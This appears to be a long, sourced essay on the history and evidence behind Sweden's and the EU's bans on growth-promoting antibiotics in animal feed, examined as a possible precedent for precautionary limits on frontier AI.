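# The European bans on growth-promoting antibiotics (1986 to 2006) as a precedent for limiting AI before harm is proved

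## Growth-promoting antibiotics, resistance and the dates of the bans

A growth promoter is an antibiotic that farmers feed in low doses to healthy animals so that they gain weight faster or need less feed. The practice became routine in the 1950s, and people have worried for almost as long that it breeds bacteria that medicines no longer kill. The Swedish Parliament banned it from January 1986, nine years before Sweden joined the European Union (EU). At the time, the law of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, expressly allowed growth promoters. The EU banned them in steps from 1997 to 2006.

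At each of these steps, scientists still disagreed about how much the practice harmed people. The episode therefore bears on whether governments may limit the most capable AI systems before anyone has proved that they cause harm. The bans' value as a precedent depends on their details, starting with what the additives were and what they did to bacteria.

### Low doses for healthy animals

Researchers came upon the growth effect by accident in the late 1940s. They had fed chickens the waste from tetracycline production as a source of vitamin B12, and the chickens grew faster than the control group. The cause turned out to be tetracycline left in the waste. Other antibiotics soon had the same effect in other species. Nearly fifty years later the reason was still unclear. In the Swedish government's *Antimicrobial feed additives* (1997), a commission under Professor Lars-Erik Edqvist called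 knowledge of the mechanism scarce, though early studies had linked the extra growth to changes in the gut bacteria. (Sweden had set up the commission to assemble the science behind its request to keep its ban inside the EU, so its judgements come from a party to the dispute. Its tables and its summaries of experiments are still among the fullest on the subject.)

The doses were small. In the 1990s EU rules allowed 5 to 20 mg of virginiamycin per kilogram of feed for slaughter pigs up to six months old, and up to 50 mg for piglets. The range for tylosin was also 5 to 20 mg for pigs up to six months old. For salinomycin it was 15 to 30 mg, and chickens could get 2.5 to 10 mg of avilamycin. Exposure was long, though. Before the Swedish ban, practically every piglet in the country ate one of two growth promoters, olaquindox or carbadox, from weaning until it left for the fattening unit at 10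 to 12 weeks. These two drugs are not strictly antibiotics, because they are synthetic rather than made by a micro-organism, but most writers on the bans include them.

Therapeutic use means giving an antibiotic to sick animals. The course is short, and the dose is higher because the drug often has to pass from the gut into the body and reach an infected organ such as the lung. Preventive use means giving an antibiotic to healthy animals to stop a disease from breaking out, for instance when piglets are weaned or when a dealer mixes animals from several farms.

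Prevention is harder to tell apart from growth promotion than these definitions suggest. The Swedish commission described prevention as close to therapy, with a veterinarian prescribing the drug for a defined and preferably short period at a dose that stops the germ. Maron, Smith and Nachman (2013), in *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*, described it as close to growth promotion, because in the farming they describe both uses commonly mean low doses over long periods. Both descriptions can be right, since practice differed between countries. The law separates the two uses by purpose, which is sometimes the only difference between them. After the Swedish ban, for example, veterinarians for a time prescribed virginiamycin to broiler chickens to prevent a bowel disease at 20 mg per kg of feed, the same dose the EU allowed for growth promotion.

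### How resistance arises and spreads

Resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive an antibiotic that used to kill them or stop their growth. Every antibiotic has a minimum inhibitory concentration for a given kind of bacterium, the level above which the bacterium stops growing. Above that level, resistant cells go on dividing with less competition from susceptible ones. Suppose that one gut bacterium in a million is resistant, and that the drug makes all the others miss one doubling in each round of growth. After twenty rounds, the resistant cells have increased relative to the others by a factor of 2 to the power of 20, roughly a million, and make up about half the population. A drug can therefore make resistance common just by favouring cells that were already resistant.

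Defenders of growth promoters argued that the doses were too low to promote resistance. The Swedish commission responded by comparing the levels in feed with those that stop the growth of enterococci, a common group of gut bacteria. Some of its figures follow, with the human medicines related to each additive.

| Growth promoter | Level in feed (mg per kg) | Level that stops enterococci (mg per kg) | Related human medicines |
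|---|---|---|---|
| Avoparcin | 5–40 | 1–2 | vancomycin, teicoplanin |
| Virginiamycin | 5–80 | 0.25–8 | pristinamycin, quinupristin/dalfopristin |
| Tylosin | 4–40 | 1–4 | erythromycin |
| Spiramycin | 5–80 | 0.5–4 | erythromycin; also a human medicine itself |
| Avilamycin | 2.5–40 | no data | everninomycins, in trials as new drugs in 1997 |

The commission conceded that the concentration of an antibiotic in the gut depends on many things besides its concentration in feed. But the gut absorbs most of these substances poorly or not at all, so their concentration probably stays high enough to inhibit bacteria in at least part of the gut. A dose too low to cure pneumonia can still change which bacteria live in the intestine.

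Experiments on animals support this, though imperfectly. Kaukas and colleagues (1988) gave small groups of chicks feed with avoparcin, virginiamycin, bacitracin, nitrovin or no growth promoter for their first three weeks. In *Enterococcus faecium*, resistance to virginiamycin, bacitracin and nitrovin rose in the groups fed the corresponding drug. The study did not report such a rise for avoparcin, which the EU would ban first. Resistance to antibiotics used for treatment was also higher in every medicated group, apparently because *E. faecium* had crowded out related species. Two earlier studies from the same research group are of little use because their control animals had also eaten growth promoters or other antibacterial drugs.

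Linton and colleagues (1988) followed commercial farms in the English county of Suffolk as olaquindox came on to the British market. Before its arrival they found no resistance to it in coliforms, the group of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. By 1984 an average of 6.14 per cent of coliforms were resistant on farms that used the drug and 0.68 per cent on farms that did not. Sampling varied and the researchers had trouble controlling how farmers managed their herds, but the direction of the results was consistent. Resistance may have spread to the farms that did not use olaquindox, because the herds were not sealed off from one another.

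Bacteria acquire resistance in two ways. A mutation can alter one of a cell's own genes, and the cell then passes the change to its descendants. Or the cell can take in a resistance gene from another bacterium, even one of a different species. Such genes often sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that a cell copies separately from its chromosome, or on transposons, stretches of DNA that can move from one place to another. Many plasmids and transposons carry the instructions for their own transfer. The most important route is probably conjugation, in which two cells make contact and one passes a copy of the DNA to the other. Viruses can also carry genes between bacteria, and some bacteria take up loose DNA from their surroundings.

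Transfer of this kind is rare per cell, but a gram of gut contents can hold billions of bacteria, so it has many chances to occur. Antibiotics can also raise the rate. In laboratory and mouse experiments, Doucet-Populaire and colleagues (1991) found that a transposon moved from an enterococcus to *Listeria*, a cause of food poisoning, at a rate of about one in ten million in the dish. Tetracycline, at a level too low to stop growth, raised the rate about tenfold. McConnell and colleagues (1991) used mice with a near-normal gut flora and gave the parents bacteria carrying a resistance plasmid. Within days of birth, the plasmid had passed to a second species in the guts of the young, but only where the parents had also received low doses of the antibiotic lincomycin.

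A single plasmid can carry several resistance genes, so a drug that favours any one of them favours them all. An additive in pig feed can therefore preserve resistance to an unrelated medicine.

Cross-resistance is more direct, because resistance to one antibiotic also protects the bacterium against a related one that attacks it at the same point. Avoparcin and vancomycin both block the building of the bacterial cell wall by binding to one of its components. A cluster of genes called *vanA* changes that component so that neither drug can bind to it firmly. Enterococci with this resistance, called vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE), can cause hard-to-treat infections in weak patients. Virginiamycin is a streptogramin, as are the human medicines pristinamycin and quinupristin/dalfopristin. Tylosin and erythromycin are both macrolides. A family of genes called *erm* makes a small change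 to the ribosome, the part of the cell that makes proteins. This change prevents binding by macrolides, lincosamides (another class of human medicines) and one of the two components of the streptogramins.

Doctors did not prescribe avoparcin or tylosin, as manufacturers could truthfully say, but bacteria that resist either drug also resist the rest of its class. The BgVV, Germany's agency for consumer health and veterinary medicine, therefore wanted feed to be free of any antibiotic that doctors also use and that can lead to cross-resistance.

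Resistance in a chicken's gut can harm a person only after several more steps. The bacteria must reach people through food, contact or the environment, then settle in them or pass resistance genes to bacteria already living there. Someone must then develop an infection and be treated with a drug that fails. A causal mechanism is the chain of steps by which an input produces a harm, and the experiments above cover only the early steps of this one. Correlational evidence shows that two things occur together, such as VRE and avoparcin use on the same farms, but does not test whether changing one changes the other. Causal proof of harm is a higher standard than either, requiring evidence that the input produces the harm in the population concerned and an estimate of how much. Under the precautionary principle, governments may guard against serious harm before science has settled whether it will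 occur.

### Who banned what, and when

Britain acted first but did not ban growth promotion. In November 1969, a committee under Professor Michael Swann reported that antibiotics in livestock posed hazards to human and animal health, "particularly at sub-therapeutic levels" (quoted in Nordeus 2019). It proposed dividing antibiotics into "feed" and "therapeutic" kinds and restricting the therapeutic kind, including penicillin and the tetracyclines, to veterinary prescription. The agriculture minister, Cledwyn Hughes, accepted the main proposals and told Parliament, "We are acting in advance of any injurious effect of antibiotics" (Hansard 1969). The committee had already found resistant strains, so he must have meant injury to people.

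| Date | Where | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 1969 | Britain | Publication of the Swann report |
| November 1985 | Sweden | Parliament passes the Feedingstuffs Act |
| January 1986 | Sweden | The Act takes effect and ends growth promotion with antibiotics |
| January 1995 | Sweden and EU | Sweden joins the EU and keeps its ban under a temporary exemption |
| 1997 | EU | Ban on avoparcin |
| 1999 | EU | Bans on virginiamycin, bacitracin, spiramycin, tylosin, carbadox and olaquindox |
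| 22 September 2003 | EU | Regulation 1831/2003 sets an end date for the rest |
| 1 January 2006 | EU | The last growth promoters leave the market |

The Swedish Act, which the farmers' federation had asked for, still allowed antibiotics in feed to prevent, relieve or cure disease. Community law at that time was based on a 1970 directive that listed permitted additives. Regulators had removed some substances from the list over the years, including penicillin and the tetracyclines, but growth promotion remained legal. A company could get a new substance added after an evaluation by the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which advised the European Commission.

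Individual countries again acted before the EU. Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995 and Germany in 1996. The Commission removed avoparcin from the list on 30 January 1997, with effect from 1 April, because, according to its *Commission Directive 97/72/EC* (1997), resistance to related human medicines "could not be ruled out". Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998, a year before the EU, and ended all use of antibiotics for growth promotion in 2000.

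After 1999, four substances were still allowed as growth promoters: monensin, salinomycin, avilamycin and flavophospholipol. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1831/2003 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) let farmers use them for that purpose until 31 December 2005. Monensin and salinomycin are also coccidiostats, drugs against a gut parasite of poultry, which the regulation exempts, so they could stay in feed for that use. The ban covered only farming inside the EU. A later regulation on veterinary medicines extended the law to imported meat and took effect in January 2022, according to Agence Europe's *France bans import of meat from farms using growth promoting antibiotics*.

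### The argument from precedent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A capability limit is a rule or commitment that stops or delays the building, release or use of AI above some level of ability. A training-input limit restricts what goes into training a model, such as the kinds of data or the amount of computing power.

Drawing lessons for new technologies from old regulatory decisions is an established habit in Europe. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* is a whole volume of such cases, with growth promoters among them and a chapter on them that Edqvist co-wrote. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

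1. Governments restricted growth promoters, an input to farming, before they had causal proof of harm to people.
2. They were right to do so.
3. Frontier AI is similar to growth promoters in the respects that made them right.
4. Therefore precautionary limits on frontier AI are justified.

The first premise is documented, but it covers several decisions, made by several governments that had different evidence. The second is a judgement about what those governments knew at the time, so later good or bad luck cannot settle it. The third cannot be tested until someone has specified which respects matter. The conclusion leaves open which limits it would justify. Both a brief delay before release and a ban on training above some amount of computing power would satisfy it.

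## Why Sweden banned growth promoters in 1986

The Swedish ban is the earliest decision covered by the first premise. Swedish agencies described the hazard in 1969, but Parliament did nothing, and in 1977 an official working group called the hazard negligible. The farmers' own federation asked for a ban in 1984 and got one within two years. This history is less tidy than the common description, which is that Sweden acted on correlational evidence of harm to people while the science was still open.

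### Warnings without a ban

In January 1969 two Centre Party members of parliament called for an inquiry into the harm that antibiotics did to people, and wrote that the use of antibiotics in feed should end as soon as possible (Börjesson and Sundman, 1969, *Angående skadeverkningarna av antibiotika*). They began with what they called animal factories, where stress and disease were common and farmers used drugs to compensate for these conditions. Their evidence on resistance came from two poultry operations. Where the chickens' feed contained chlortetracycline and penicillin, 70 per cent of the bacterial strains from the birds and 30 per cent of those from their keepers were resistant to tetracycline. Where the feed contained no antibiotics, the figures were 6.8 and 5 per cent.

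This was weak correlational evidence, since two farms can differ in many ways besides their feed. It also concerned the bacteria that people carried, and nobody in the comparison had fallen ill. The two members went further and supposed that the resistant bacteria causing problems in Swedish hospitals probably came from livestock.

The parliamentary committee that handled the motion asked four agencies for their views. Its report, Allmänna beredningsutskottet's *Utlåtande i anledning av motioner angående skadeverkningarna av antibiotika* (1969), is a good record of what Swedish officials believed at the time. None of the agencies knew of any harm in Sweden. Medical experts saw no support for the claim about hospitals, where resistant bacteria had appeared before farmers began to put antibiotics in feed. The agricultural marketing board, which licensed feed, objected that the chickens had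 eaten twice the permitted amount of antibiotic, and that Sweden did not allow penicillin in feed at all. The board estimated that growth promoters saved roughly 3 per cent of feed, worth about 20 million kronor a year, while the drugs cost about 1 million kronor. It even considered it an open question whether antibiotics were trace elements that animals needed.

The National Board of Health and Welfare also had no proof of harm, but it drew a different conclusion. It held that low doses in feed could make bacteria resistant and that this resistance could then spread to other species of bacteria. It also held that a drug used only in feed could produce resistance to related medicines, and the EU ended the use of avoparcin for this reason 28 years later. The board wanted great caution and wanted farmers to improve hygiene until they no longer needed growth promoters. The Veterinary Board agreed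 that antibiotics should, in principle, be used only to treat disease.

In 1969, Parliament already had the main scientific case for the 1986 ban. But even the two worried agencies advised waiting for a British inquiry then under way, and the committee recommended no action.

### The British line

Professor Swann's inquiry divided antibiotics into feed and therapeutic kinds. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) uses government files to show that this distinction was already about a decade old. Britain had legalised penicillin and chlortetracycline in feed in 1953, a step the agriculture minister privately regarded as a medical experiment. By 1960 the veterinary researcher Herbert Williams Smith had found that 67 per cent of the tetracycline-fed pigs he tested carried tetracycline-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a cause of wound infections. People who looked after medicated animals carried largely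 the same resistant strains as the animals.

Williams Smith presented data of this kind to a government subcommittee in June 1960. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist who defended growth promoters, asked him for conclusive evidence that resistant bacteria on farms had done harm, and he had none. The members compromised. Farmers would keep the growth promoters they already had, but regulators would license new ones only if human and veterinary medicine had no use for them. This was reasonable given what experts thought at the time, which was that resistance passed only from a bacterium to its descendants and would therefore fade once farmers stopped using the drug.

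By the time Swann's committee sat, researchers had established that bacteria pass resistance genes to one another, and from 1965 there was evidence that resistant salmonella was spreading from animals to people. A speaker in the Commons debate on the report said the salmonella caused a deadly diarrhoea in calves and food poisoning in people (Hansard, 1970). Farmers had used antibiotics freely on those calves to control the disease, so Britain's most alarming evidence about people was more relevant to treatment and prevention than to growth promotion.

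Swann still kept the older dividing line. A feed antibiotic should have "little or no application as therapeutic agents in man or animals", as quoted in *Organic Acids and Potential for Modifying the Avian Gastrointestinal Tract*, and it should not make a prescribed drug less effective by breeding resistant bacteria. The committee judged penicillin, two tetracyclines, tylosin and the sulphonamides unsuitable. Read strictly, the second half of the test rules out any growth promoter that causes cross-resistance to a medicine, but European law did not apply it that way. According to *The Swedish experience* (Grundin, Blanco-Penedo and colleagues, 2020), the 1970 directive had no provision for withdrawing a growth promoter if doctors later began to use a drug of the same class. Tylosin, which Swann had judged unsuitable, remained a legal growth promoter in the EU until 1999.

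### The working group of 1977

Swann's report set off a wider debate in Sweden and led the Board of Agriculture to reassess feed antibiotics. The main source for what followed is the report of Edqvist's commission (SOU, 1997). In 1977 the board's working group accepted that growth promoters carried a risk of increasing resistance, but called the impact "negligible".

The group's reason was that the additives in use acted mainly on gram-positive bacteria, a large class that includes enterococci and staphylococci, which it believed did not transfer resistance. Later work on enterococci proved this wrong, but the belief was compatible with the Swedish findings at the time. Researchers had recently documented transmissible resistance in *E. coli* from Swedish calves and pigs (Wierup, Wahlström and Bengtsson, 2021, *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*), but *E. coli*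 is gram-negative, so the group's claim did not cover it.

The reasoning was incomplete even by the standards of 1977, because a resistant bacterium can move from an animal to a person without transferring its genes to another bacterium. Williams Smith's staphylococci, which are gram-positive, had apparently done this. The one sentence the commission quotes from the group deals only with the transfer of resistance between bacteria.

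The group proposed stricter approval requirements to limit the possible risks, but it did not recommend a ban. It acknowledged that growth promoters raised production and prevented some diseases. It also recorded that consumers disliked additives of every kind, which turned out to matter more than the microbiology.

### The farmers' request

Growth promoters were then in practically all Swedish feed for pigs and broiler chickens. Nevertheless, according to Nordeus, the Federation of Swedish Farmers (LRF) adopted a policy in 1981 that favoured a restrictive use of antibiotics, well controlled by society. In 1984 it wrote to the Ministry of Agriculture asking for a ban on antibacterial feed additives. According to the commission, farmers had grown sceptical of the additives and feared continued use would damage consumer confidence.

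Accounts differ on how this started. Grundin and colleagues say it began when the media revealed that Swedish farmers gave healthy animals thirty tonnes of antibiotics a year. They say the LRF reacted to the ensuing debate by petitioning for a ban to improve farming's image. (They also report that 53.4 tonnes of antibiotics were sold for animals in 1984, of which growth promoters made up 36 per cent, or about 19 tonnes. The thirty tonnes may have included preventive use, or come from an earlier year.) Wierup and colleagues also think the request was probably in part a response to public debate about animal husbandry, which had run since the mid-1970s and threatened trust in Swedish meat. They also take the request as a sign that farmers knew about resistance.

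One of the farmers, Sven-Erik Johansson, a pig farmer from Västerås, gives a different account in an interview for the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences' *Four decades without antibiotics in animal feed*. His worry began when his crops did badly on a farm he had taken on in the late 1960s, which had been without animals for thirty years. Researchers told him that the organisms in the soil were out of balance. He asked whether manure from pigs fed on antibiotics could make this worse, and whether the drugs left traces in the meat. The experts thought the manure and the meat were safe but could not be certain. He switched to feed without growth promoters, although it cost more because it was not the standard product.

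Johansson and others then began keeping pigs of different ages apart, cleaning between groups and vaccinating. He described the results at local meetings of pig farmers, and by the time someone drafted a motion for the LRF, many members were ready to vote for it. Some of the larger pig producers were upset and voted against it.

One man's memory after almost forty years cannot establish who moved first, and farmers' meetings and newspaper stories could easily have influenced each other. But his account is useful evidence about motives because it does not mention antibiotic resistance. He cared about soil, residues and good husbandry, and he backed a ban because he had already found that he could manage without the drugs.

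Farmers also had practical reasons. By the 1980s calf producers had largely given up growth promoters after repeated trials gave doubtful results. Chicken producers were more concerned about salmonella. In 1953 an outbreak from a Swedish slaughterhouse had killed 90 people and made more than 9,000 ill, and Sweden then built an unusually strict control system under which the authorities destroyed infected flocks. After Smith and Tucker reported in 1978 and 1980 that avoparcin affected how salmonella colonised chickens and how much of it they shed, the Swedish industry switched to virginiamycin. In 1984, the year of the LRF's letter, the state stopped compensating broiler producers for the cost of eradicating salmonella. No source connects this change to the letter, but from then on any additive that made salmonella worse would have cost those producers money.

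Unlike a voluntary policy, a ban also stops a country's farmers from undercutting one another by using growth promoters. Johansson paid extra for unmedicated feed while his competitors did not. Once the law applied to every Swedish farmer, unmedicated feed became the standard product.

### The Feedingstuffs Act and its stated grounds

The ministry responded with a bill for a new Feedingstuffs Act, which the commission cites as Government Bill 1984/85:146 and Nordeus as number 149. The commission dates Parliament's vote to November 1985, which is probably too late. Sweden numbers its statutes in sequence through the year, and the Feedingstuffs Act is number 295 of 1985. Jordbruksdepartementet's *Lag (1985:342) om kontroll av husdjur m. m* (1985), an act on the control of livestock, is dated 23 May 1985, so the Feedingstuffs Act was presumably law by then.

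According to the commission, the bill gave these grounds for the ban:

- the risk of increased resistance
- in particular, the risk of cross-resistance to other substances
- the risk that animals would become more susceptible to salmonella and other gut infections

All the grounds were risks rather than injuries that had already happened to anyone. The resistance grounds repeat what the National Board of Health and Welfare had written in 1969. Only the salmonella ground had clearly gained support since 1977, through the work on avoparcin, and it concerned first the health of animals and second that of the people who ate them. The commission mentions no finding between 1977 and 1984 that overturned the working group's view of gram-positive bacteria, and it doesn't explain how the ministry came to set that view aside.

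The commission did not mention harm to humans, which suggests that the bill contained no evidence of injured patients. The commission was defending the ban, so it had every reason to point out such evidence.

The Act banned the use of any antibiotic to promote growth, regardless of the drug's importance to medicine. Veterinarians could still prescribe the same substances to treat or prevent disease, so the ban moved control over feed antibiotics from the feed trade to the veterinary profession. Sweden was well placed to do this because most of its farm veterinarians worked for the state, pharmacies handled all drug deliveries, and veterinarians could not sell antibiotics for profit.

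Parliament also used the Act for purposes that had little to do with toxicology. In 1988 Sweden banned feed made from animals that had died on their own or that farmers had put down rather than slaughtered. The government explained in a 1998 bill, *Ändringar i foderlagen*, that the reason had been mainly ethical. Swedish legislators in the 1980s regulated feed partly according to what the public would accept.

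### Why Britain and Sweden drew different lines

Britain and Sweden had both heard that feed antibiotics bred resistance, and neither had proof that growth promotion had made people ill. If anything, Britain had the stronger evidence about people, from Williams Smith's staphylococci and the salmonella from calves. Yet Britain passed the narrower rule, so the strength of the evidence cannot explain the difference.

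*How Political Cultures Produce Different Antibiotic Policies in Agriculture* (Begemann, Perkins and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difference between Britain and Sweden to political style. British governments used expert committees to take the issue out of public debate, while Sweden's consensus politics led to a shared discussion in which several kinds of concern counted. The documents fit this explanation. The British subcommittee of 1960 debated in private whether resistance did harm, and animal welfare or public distaste could hardly have decided the matter there. The Swedish motion of 1969 included those concerns from its first page.

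Style explains only part of the difference. Kirchhelle attributes the British compromise to corporatism, a system in which organised interests settle policy privately with the ministries. Sweden had a good deal of corporatism too. The LRF held regular formal negotiations with the government, which supported most farm production through regulated prices. But the two countries' farmers' organisations wanted different things. In the 1960s Britain's National Farmers' Union pressed for unrestricted access to antibiotics and offered voluntary self-regulation in return, while British veterinarians wanted control over a profitable trade. A rule that divided the drugs into two groups gave each side something. Sweden's main farming lobby asked for the whole practice to end, so the government had much less to bargain over.

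Timing also mattered, because Swann's committee reported before its division between medical and non-medical antibiotics had been tried. By the mid-1970s, Kirchhelle writes, it was clear that British farming still depended on antibiotics and that supposedly non-medical growth promoters could select for resistance to medical drugs. Sweden made its decision a decade later. It had also been close to Swann's position before Swann reported. In 1969 Sweden already barred penicillin from feed, and its National Institute of Public Health wanted all antibiotics with medical uses removed from feed if possible. The next restriction therefore had to fall on the remaining drugs.

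### What kind of evidence the ban rested on

Correlational evidence existed by 1985, including the poultry figures in the 1969 motion and Williams Smith's findings on pigs. But it linked feed to the bacteria that animals and their keepers carried, and it mostly concerned tetracyclines and penicillin. By the 1980s, Swedish farmers were feeding olaquindox or carbadox to piglets and virginiamycin to broilers. Nothing in the surviving accounts of the bill suggests that the ministry had even correlational evidence linking those additives to infections in people.

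Sweden had a plausible mechanism by which growth promoters could cause harm. Experiments supported the early steps, but the later ones were assumed, and Sweden's own experts had disagreed about one of them. Grundin and colleagues describe the ban as resting on the precautionary principle, since the consequences for health were uncertain. That is a fair description of the decision's structure but an incomplete explanation, because the same mechanism was already under discussion in 1969, when Parliament chose to wait, and the official assessment of resistance in 1977 expressed less concern than the one in 1969. The clearest change by 1984 was political: the public had come to distrust the practice, and farmers had decided that defending it was not worth the damage to their reputation.

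The health grounds still mattered. The LRF's worry about confidence made sense only because people had heard that the drugs might be dangerous, and the ministry listed resistance first among its reasons. A hazard that experts considered possible justified the ban, and the farmers' request made it easy to pass. If the farm lobby had opposed the ban, the same evidence might well have led to another inquiry instead.

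Sweden's Parliament acted in 1986 before there was even correlational evidence that the additives in question made people ill, and the industry that the law restrained consented to it. Calling the ban a case of acting on correlation therefore overstates the evidence and leaves out the industry's consent. The first premise of the argument from precedent holds for Sweden in a stronger form than its defenders usually claim, but the case offers little guidance on whether a government should impose a limit that the regulated industry opposes. Denmark and Germany faced that question over avoparcin in the 1990s, when manufacturers contested the science and there was much better data on resistant bacteria.

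## What the evidence showed, and when

By the time Denmark, Germany and the European Commission banned avoparcin in the mid-1990s, researchers had counted resistant bacteria on farms, in meat and in healthy people. Sweden had no comparable data in 1985. But the new data supported some parts of the case against growth promoters much better than others. The argument that they harm people consists of five successive claims, and any of them can be true while the next is false.

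| Claim | Evidence by 1986 | Evidence by 1997–1999 | Evidence by 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding the drug favours resistant bacteria in animals | Experiments, the best with tetracycline | Experiment for tylosin; mechanism and correlation for avoparcin | The same, plus monitoring since the first bans |
| Resistant bacteria or their genes reach people | Experiment on one farm; before-and-after data from East Germany | Correlation for VRE; matching gene variants | Genes still match, but most hospital strains differ from animal strains |
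| They persist or spread in people | Correlation: carriers with no farm contact | Experiment: volunteers carried animal VRE for three weeks | Little change |
| Patients come to harm | Correlation and tracing for salmonella, mostly from other uses of antibiotics | No traced case for avoparcin | Expert agreement on farm antibiotics as a whole |
| The harm is large | No estimate for growth promoters | No estimate for growth promoters | No estimate for growth promoters |

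### Levy's chickens

The best-known experiment took place on a small farm in the mid-1970s. Stuart Levy, a doctor and microbiologist at Tufts University in Massachusetts, and his colleagues gave chickens feed containing a low dose of oxytetracycline. They took weekly stool samples from the people who lived on the farm and from their neighbours. Within a week, nearly all the bacteria in the chickens' guts were resistant to tetracycline. Resistance rose more slowly in the farm's residents and did not rise in the neighbours.

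*Changes in intestinal flora of farm personnel* (1976) reported that, five to six months into the experiment, more than 80 per cent of the bacteria were resistant in 31.3 per cent of the residents' samples and 6.8 per cent of the neighbours'. All of these samples came from a few people, so counting people is safer. Seven of the 11 residents had at least two such samples, compared with three of the 24 neighbours. If living on the farm made no difference, the probability of so wide a gap would be about 0.4 per cent, based on an exact test. The resistant bacteria also carried transferable plasmids with resistance to several other antibiotics.

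Later accounts often misreport these figures. The National Academy of Medicine's *Antibiotic Resistance in Humans and Animals*, for instance, gives more than 80 per cent resistant bacteria in the workers' stool and less than 7 per cent in the neighbours'. The first figure is the threshold a sample had to pass, while the second is the share of the neighbours' samples that passed it. Most of the farm residents' samples also fell below the threshold.

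Levy then took the drug out of the feed. Six months later, according to the National Academy of Medicine, eight of the ten people tested had no tetracycline-resistant bacteria, and one of the other two had very few. *Unveiling the Impact of Antibiotics and Alternative Methods for Animal Husbandry* more cautiously reports that resistance returned to about the level of the neighbours, who had some resistance themselves. In both accounts, resistance in the same people rose after the drug was introduced and fell after it was removed. This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between two farms, like the one in the Swedish motion of 1969.

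Tattevin's *Landmark papers on the consequences of antibiotic use in farm animals* describes a companion experiment that tested how the resistance spread. Levy's group gave four chickens *E. coli* carrying a recognisable plasmid and put two in each of two cages with 50 other birds. One cage got feed with tetracycline and the other got plain feed. Two more cages of 50 birds, one on each kind of feed, stood about 50 feet away. Resistance spread through the medicated cage and reached the distant medicated cage, but it did not spread in either cage on plain feed. The researchers also looked for the plasmid in 11 family members and three laboratory workers. They found it in two people, and it soon disappeared from both. Tattevin attributes this to the fact that neither was taking an antibiotic.

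Bacteria or plasmids could pass from chickens to people but did not necessarily stay. This leaves some doubt about how the residents in the main experiment came to carry more resistant bacteria. They may have picked them up from the birds, or they may have swallowed feed dust containing the drug, which could have favoured resistant bacteria they already carried. The 1976 paper is consistent with both, since it refers to contact with the chickens and the feed. Either way, the feed caused the change. But the dust route endangers only people who handle medicated feed, while bacteria from the birds could also reach people who eat chicken.

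The experiment was a single trial on one farm, and it involved a different drug and kind of bacterium from those in dispute in Sweden. None of the farm's residents fell ill. Even so, by 1986 it had established that low doses of antibiotics in feed could increase resistance in bacteria carried by people as well as by animals.

### A growth promoter that doctors never used

Tetracycline is a common human medicine, so resistance to it in the general population could come from doctors' prescriptions. The source of resistance was easier to trace in East Germany, where pig farmers used nourseothricin from 1981. This drug belongs to a class of antibiotics too toxic to the kidneys for human medicine. Webb, Angulo and colleagues (2017), in *Illustrative examples of probable transfer of resistance determinants from food animals*, found no record of earlier use of the class in East German animals or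 people.

Resistance to it had been rare before 1981, and where it did occur, it came from mutations that bacteria could not pass to one another. Within a year, researchers found *E. coli* with a transferable resistance gene in pigs, in sewage and in farm workers. By 1983 they had found it in these shares of *E. coli* isolates:

- 33 per cent of 306 from piglets
- 18 per cent of 377 from farm workers
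- 17 per cent of 334 from the workers' families
- 16 per cent of 266 from outpatients in the same region with no apparent contact with pigs

They found none in piglets or people in regions where farmers did not use the drug.

The last three figures are almost equal. If people had caught the bacteria only by handling pigs, the outpatients should have had far less resistance than the workers. The gene must have travelled by some other route, perhaps through food or from person to person, but the survey cannot show which.

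There are gaps in the evidence. Few researchers had looked for this resistance before 1981, and the studies did not record what other antibiotics the pigs or people had taken. The gene often travels with genes for resistance to streptomycin and other drugs, so the use of those drugs could have helped it spread. After East Germany stopped using nourseothricin in the late 1980s, researchers kept finding the gene, and in more species, including the *Shigella* bacteria that cause dysentery. The results from Levy's farm had suggested that resistance fades once the drug is gone, but this case showed that it can persist.

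The case was as close to a natural experiment on growth promotion as anyone had in the 1980s, and much of the data predated the Swedish ban. The Swedish commission's account of the bill does not mention it. The case could not show harm to patients, because no doctor was prescribing the drug that had stopped working. Webb and colleagues reported that only one per cent of 28 isolates from urinary infections were resistant, which presumably means a single isolate.

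### Avoparcin and VRE on farms

Doctors in France and Britain first reported transferable vancomycin resistance in enterococci in 1986, the year the Swedish ban took effect. By then, European farmers had used avoparcin for about a decade. But researchers did not look for vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE) in farm animals until the 1990s, because they did not regard enterococci as a cause of food-borne disease, so no one knows whether animals carried VRE before patients did.

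British researchers reported vancomycin-resistant enterococci (VRE) in pigs in 1994. *Food Animals and Antimicrobials* (Marshall and Levy, 2011) reports that some strains from farms and sewage exactly matched hospital strains under the typing method then in use. A German group then found VRE in pigs, poultry and people outside hospitals, and suggested that the growth promoter avoparcin was the cause.

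The fullest account from the period is by Wegener, Aarestrup and colleagues (1999), in *Use of antimicrobial growth promoters in food animals and Enterococcus faecium resistance*. They worked at the Danish Veterinary Laboratory, which did much of the research, and they favoured the bans. They compared farms in three ways:

| Comparison | With VRE, exposed | With VRE, not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Poultry flocks, conventional v. without growth promoters | 5 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
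| Pig herds, with v. without avoparcin | 8 of 12 | 2 of 10 |
| Broiler flocks, with v. without avoparcin | 11 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

VRE was 5.5 times as common in broiler flocks that got avoparcin, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.2 to 13.9. For pigs the ratio was 3.3, but the interval ran from 1.1 to 10.0, so the true effect could have been very small or very large. (The journalist Sharon Levy (2014), in *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock*, writes that 80 per cent of chickens on conventional farms carried VRE. Wegener and colleagues give 80 per cent as the highest share of positive samples in any one flock.)

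The same pattern appeared between countries. Researchers had found VRE in livestock in all eight countries on Wegener and colleagues' list that had used avoparcin (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Norway). They had not found it in Sweden, which did not use avoparcin, or in the United States, which never approved the drug because of evidence that it could cause cancer. But the comparison includes only two countries that did not use avoparcin, and they differed from the others in other ways too. Sweden, for example, had stopped using all growth promoters at once.

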